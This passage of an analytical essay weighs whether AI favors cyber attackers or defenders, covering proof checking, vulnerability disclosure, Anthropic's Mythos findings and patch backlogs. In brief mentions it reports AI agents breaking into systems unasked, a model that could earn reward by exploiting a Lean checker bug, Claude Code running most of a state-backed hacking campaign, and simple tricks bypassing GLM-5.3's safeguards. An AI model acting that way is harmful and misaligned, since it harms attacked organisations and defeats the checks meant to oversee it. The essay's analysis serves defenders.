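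Hidden assumptions cause similar trouble. Nakagawa and Buchberger (2026) had an AI system formalize and prove a result about a light puzzle. The proof checker accepted the proof, but Buchberger noticed that the formal version contained unstated assumptions, and they warn in their slides against trusting such a result. This mistake does little harm in a puzzle, but in the clinic, a proof might assume that the list always has ten entries while another program is deleting some of them.

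An interview at the same Miami event with Aaron Portnoy, an early organizer of the Pwn2Own hacking contest, points to a related weakness. Vulnerabilities occur at the boundaries between systems, not inside them, according to Three Buddy Problem's *Aaron Portnoy on Pwn2Own, the End of Easy Bugs, and AI-Fueled Offense* (2026). If that is right, proofs about single programs will miss many of the flaws that matter unless someone also specifies how the programs may interact. The notes to Portnoy's interview include a chapter on "why offense just transcended defense", almost the reverse of the chapter title in the notes to Adams's.

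Old code is the largest practical obstacle. The programmers who wrote it may have left, and they rarely wrote it with proof in mind, so someone has to work out what it was meant to do before proving that it does it. The tools also struggle with large programs, which makes an operating system much harder to verify than a sorting algorithm. One step is generating the statements to be proved, such as "1 ≤ n ≤ 10" above. In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, acknowledged that this step "has not scaled so far" inside such checkers.

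*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that the enthusiasm for machine-checked proof assumes the checker is reliable, and calls that assumption "at least somewhat flawed". The danger grows if AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, because a model could earn the reward by exploiting a bug in Lean. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) liked formal verification as one tool among several but complained that many papers overstated what it could do. Models have since made proofs much easier to write, but that doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

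### Flaws that may already be public

The last chapter of Adams's interview includes the phrase "every LLM bug is a public bug", where LLM stands for large language model. The phrase may not be hers, because the hosts seem to have been putting the idea to their guests. The notes to *Federico Kirschbaum on XBOW AI hackers and the future of pen testing*, an interview by the same hosts at the same event, also include the question of whether a bug found by a language model is "public by definition".

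If one person finds a flaw by asking a widely available model, other people can ask the same model. Finders often keep a report secret for 90 days. Suppose 200 other people are examining the same program, and each has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in that time. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The first finder can't know whether that person is a volunteer or a criminal.

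Maintainers of open-source software were already arguing about this in spring 2026. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for the cloud software project OpenStack, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Stanley also worried that maintainers might be putting secret reports at risk by using public AI services to write fixes and announcements.

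A bug hunter posting as ROI AI (2026) replied in the same thread that people were overclaiming. ROI AI had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, and Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. This is a small sample from an interested party, but it is relevant evidence because independent finders should keep reporting the same flaws if models really make them public. ROI AI also thought duplicates helped show which flaws to fix first, and was unhappy that OpenStack had made one serious report public.

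The claim is too strong as a general rule, because models give different answers on different runs, and some flaws take a lot of computing power or an unusual prompt to find. It works better as advice about urgency, since a maintainer who assumes that attackers may already know about a flaw will fix it quickly. The maintainer still has no reason to publish the details before the fix is ready, because that would inform every attacker who hadn't looked.

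Secrecy also fails in more ordinary ways. In October 2026, a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, led governments to take sites offline. Three Buddy Problem covered the disputes that followed over broken secrecy agreements and who had found the flaw first. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. By June, the same hosts were discussing the "death of the patch window" in *Mythos, Fable, and Anthropic's Big Trust Problem*.

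Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, betting that secrecy could still gain time. The company gave access to roughly 50 organizations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Adams's interview covered the debate over whether the model was "too dangerous to release", but the notes contain no view from her on the restriction.

If flaws become public once a widely available model can find them, then a flaw that only Mythos could find stayed private for a while, and restricting access to Mythos gave its partners a head start. The length of that head start depended on everyone else's models and skill. By October 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, had built a system on older Claude models that wrote exploits for the core of Windows. The system came "within a hair of Mythos", according to Three Buddy Problem, and cost about $180 per exploit chain.

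## How do Adams's views stand up against the fear of AI-enabled attack?

Most people who expect AI to favor attackers accept that it can help defenders too, but they doubt that defenders will use it quickly enough. A proof protects the clinic only after somebody has written the specification, corrected the code and installed the new version, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of that.

### Why attackers may gain more

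In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) argued that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI much better than defenders can. If an AI agent breaks into only one clinic in a hundred, a criminal who uses it against a thousand clinics still gets into ten. Defenders need far more reliable tools. If an automatic guard wrongly locks out one user in a hundred, fifty people at a hospital with 5,000 staff can't work, and Withers warns that an intruder could provoke such lockouts on purpose. Patches carry a similar risk. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers widely in July 2024, so careful owners test updates before installing them, which takes time.

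Withers also worried about the cost of running the models. The best ones do better the longer they run, and a defender has to pay to search every program it relies on, while an attacker can pay to search just one. This argument is weaker for shared software, where one thorough search by the maker serves every user, than for custom programs that only one company runs. Withers also noted that the price of any given level of capability had been falling at least tenfold a year.

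In September 2025, Withers thought AI had so far helped defenders on balance. Withers gave the attackers' case more pages because its consequences would be worse, not necessarily because the evidence for it was stronger. Withers also described AI that could carry out a whole attack by itself as speculative, which is now out of date. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the program that gave selected defenders early access to the model.

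Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, looked at the organizations least likely to benefit from Adams's methods, which they call "trailing-edge". These companies have old software and too few security staff, and they often install patches late. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Even Equifax, a large credit agency with a security department, overlooked one old server after a patch came out in March 2017. Attackers got in that May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

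Many such companies have escaped so far because attacking them wasn't profitable. Say a break-in takes $8,000 of skilled labor, works one time in five and brings a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is only $4,000, so nobody tries. If AI cuts the labor to $500, the company becomes a good target without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone expect this to happen across the economy, and they wrote that how fast fixes are produced was not the bottleneck for most systems. That claim directly challenges the value of AIxCC, which sped up the production of fixes.

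The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the most general version of the argument. Its authors judge that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term because finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving staff all "compress readily into fewer steps and less time". A faster model helps less with defenders' work, which includes checking alerts, coordinating several teams and keeping software working across a whole organization. This is expert judgment, and the authors acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs either kind of work.

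### Offense first, defense later

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side from the existing literature. Defenders design the systems under attack and can watch their own networks, while attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, and have less bureaucracy. Some of the arguments sound contradictory but apply to different things. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but must also get through every layer of defense. One flaw may be enough to enter the clinic's network, but the patient records may still sit behind two more barriers.

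AI weakens the argument that attacks take time and strengthens the argument that defenders can watch their networks, since a model can read far more logs than a person can. It doesn't change the attacker's freedom to choose a target. Lohn, a CSET researcher, named no overall winner and called the individual assessments preliminary. Having nine arguments on each side doesn't mean the sides are evenly matched, because one argument may matter more than the other seventeen.

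Several authors who fear the next few years expect defenders to do better afterwards. The National Academies describe a future in which defenders continuously search for flaws, patch them, verify code and watch for intruders. The Academies think this could give defenders a lasting advantage, because defenders see more of their own systems than attackers do. Murphy and Stone also expect a shift toward defense in the long run, as AI reviews more code before anyone installs it.

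Better flaw-finding on both sides can help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so on average they have 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, 9 again when p is 0.9, and about 1 when p is 0.99. Murphy and Stone credit Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with the general result, published in 2019, that extra investment on both sides helps attackers when the total is low and defenders when it is high. The calculation with 100 flaws assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that defenders instantly fix whatever they find, which has been a poor assumption in 2026.

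### What happened to the flaws Mythos found

In about a month, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, Mythos built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

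Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that most of these, 1,587, were real, but only 1,094 were serious, so the model often overestimated how bad a flaw was.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then, or 14%. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches, but it conceded a "genuine problem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it makes patching look faster than it was.

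By autumn the backlog had grown. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. On 2 November the company's dashboard showed 37,966 candidates and 6,009 confirmed flaws, and its public ledger listed 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Four weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that 629 of the same 5,087 had been patched. These figures put the patched share at about 4% or about 12%. The difference may come from how patches were counted, since Anthropic had said in May that some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it. The shares aren't comparable with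 May's 14%, which covered only serious flaws, but neither suggests that maintainers were catching up.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, called the numbers "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He is too harsh in comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, because most of those findings were unchecked candidates that maintainers couldn't have fixed. It is harder to excuse the lack of progress between 8 September and 2 November, when the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Garrity also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which sends findings without human review.

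Organizations that fix their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own code at once, while an open-source project usually has to wait for a volunteer to make the fix. This supports Adams's view that defenders gain from controlling their software, at least where the defender has paid staff. It also complicates Murphy and Stone's point about bottlenecks. In 2025 they could cite Google's claim that, within about 90 days, makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws its Project Zero team reported, but a year later fixes had become scarce too.

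Anthropic has started to put more of its support into disclosure, repair and deployment. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens the secrecy period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says other people's models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. This is a milder form of the "public bug" claim in the notes to Adams's interview, and Anthropic has thousands of cases to draw on. The policy makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

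### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025, Withers reported that experts generally thought AI helped attackers most with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access. Fluent AI-written messages lack the typos that used to reveal fraud. State-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using chatbots for research, translation and coding, but the companies running the chatbots hadn't seen new kinds of attack.

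Two months later Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organizations and broke into a few. By the company's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. It also produced false information, including passwords that didn't work, which the operators then had to check. The campaign fits Withers's argument well, because the attackers got into some of their targets with a tool so unreliable that a defender would stop using it.

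The restriction on Mythos kept comparable exploit-building ability away from most attackers for about five months. Then the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and run. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government testing center had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

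More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the fear of AI-enabled attack, but a month is short, and when an attacker runs a model on private machines, no company has a record of it. VulnCheck also knew of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which is another reason for calm. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, patches may have arrived first, or attackers may have had easier ways in.

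Anthropic's investigators disrupted various malicious operations in the eight months to September 2026, according to the company's *Security* news page. Such reports cover only what one company caught on its own service, so they can't give a rate for all attackers. AI agents have also broken into systems without being asked to, which doesn't fit the idea of a contest between attackers and defenders.

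### One flaw on a calendar

The following example uses invented numbers and isn't Adams's. Both sides get the same model on day 0 and find the same flaw on day 5. Defenders take 14 days to write and test a patch and another 60 to install it everywhere, so they finish on day 79. Attackers have an exploit on day 6, so the last machine to get the patch is exposed for 73 days.

| What changes | Exploit ready | Last machine patched | Days exposed |
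|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 6 | Day 79 | 73 |
| Patch takes 1 day | Day 6 | Day 66 | 60 |
| Installation takes 14 days | Day 6 | Day 33 | 27 |
| Attackers get the model 90 days late | Day 96 | Day 79 | 0 |
| The same, but attackers learn the flaw from the patch | Day 20 | Day 79 | 59 |

Nearly instant patch writing, the skill that AIxCC tested, shortens the 73-day gap by 13 days. Faster installation shortens it by 46. The 90-day delay closes the gap completely, but only if attackers can't use older tools to work out the flaw once the patch is public on day 19. Murphy and Stone give reason to think attackers can. One of them used a 2024 model and the projects' public history of code changes to turn several published descriptions of serious flaws into working exploits within hours.

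Mythos's partners had about 150 days instead of 90. At the pace in the table, that would have been enough time for any flaw they found in roughly the first 80 days, if someone confirmed and reported it at once. But most of the candidate flaws in open-source software were still waiting for human review when GLM-5.3 came out.

### Where the disagreement lies

Adams and her critics mostly agree about deploying patches, which she has treated as a weak point of defense since 2021. As far as the record shows, her answer is to reduce the number of patches that need deploying. INGOTS was meant to identify the most important flaws, and security checks inside coding tools would stop some flaws before release. Neither would patch a forgotten server like Equifax's, and the notes to her 2026 interview and the abstracts of her 2025 keynotes include no remedy for that.

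People disagree more sharply about who should get strong models first. The National Academies think restrictions may gain some time but will be incomplete and temporary. Withers points out that nobody had established whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one finds. If it does, defenders who get the stronger model early can fix the flaws that attackers would find later. If models find different flaws, as human researchers do, defenders will miss some however long their head start. The notes to Adams's interview record no opinion of hers on this. AIxCC's open-source requirement suggests she has some comfort with openness, though the rule was DARPA's.

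Whether defenders can ever catch up depends partly on whether flaws run out. Withers considers the supply effectively inexhaustible in complex software as people write it now. If so, better tools will keep finding more. The arithmetic above favors defenders in the end only because it starts with a fixed 100 flaws. In 2021 Adams agreed with Withers, but her later interest in proof engines suggests a way to reduce the supply, because a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once. Withers also allows that a fundamental change in how people develop software could alter the conclusion. The dispute is therefore about how much software people will verify, and how soon.

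The last disagreement is about how much of the problem lies in software. If an attacker persuades the clinic's receptionist to give up a password, the appointment program will work as specified and show the attacker every appointment the receptionist can see. AI clearly helps with that kind of deception, and neither patches nor proofs do much to stop it. Two-factor authentication does, but most British businesses in the survey didn't have it. Adams's 2025 abstracts and the notes to her 2026 interview are about flaws in code and don't include an answer from her on this point.
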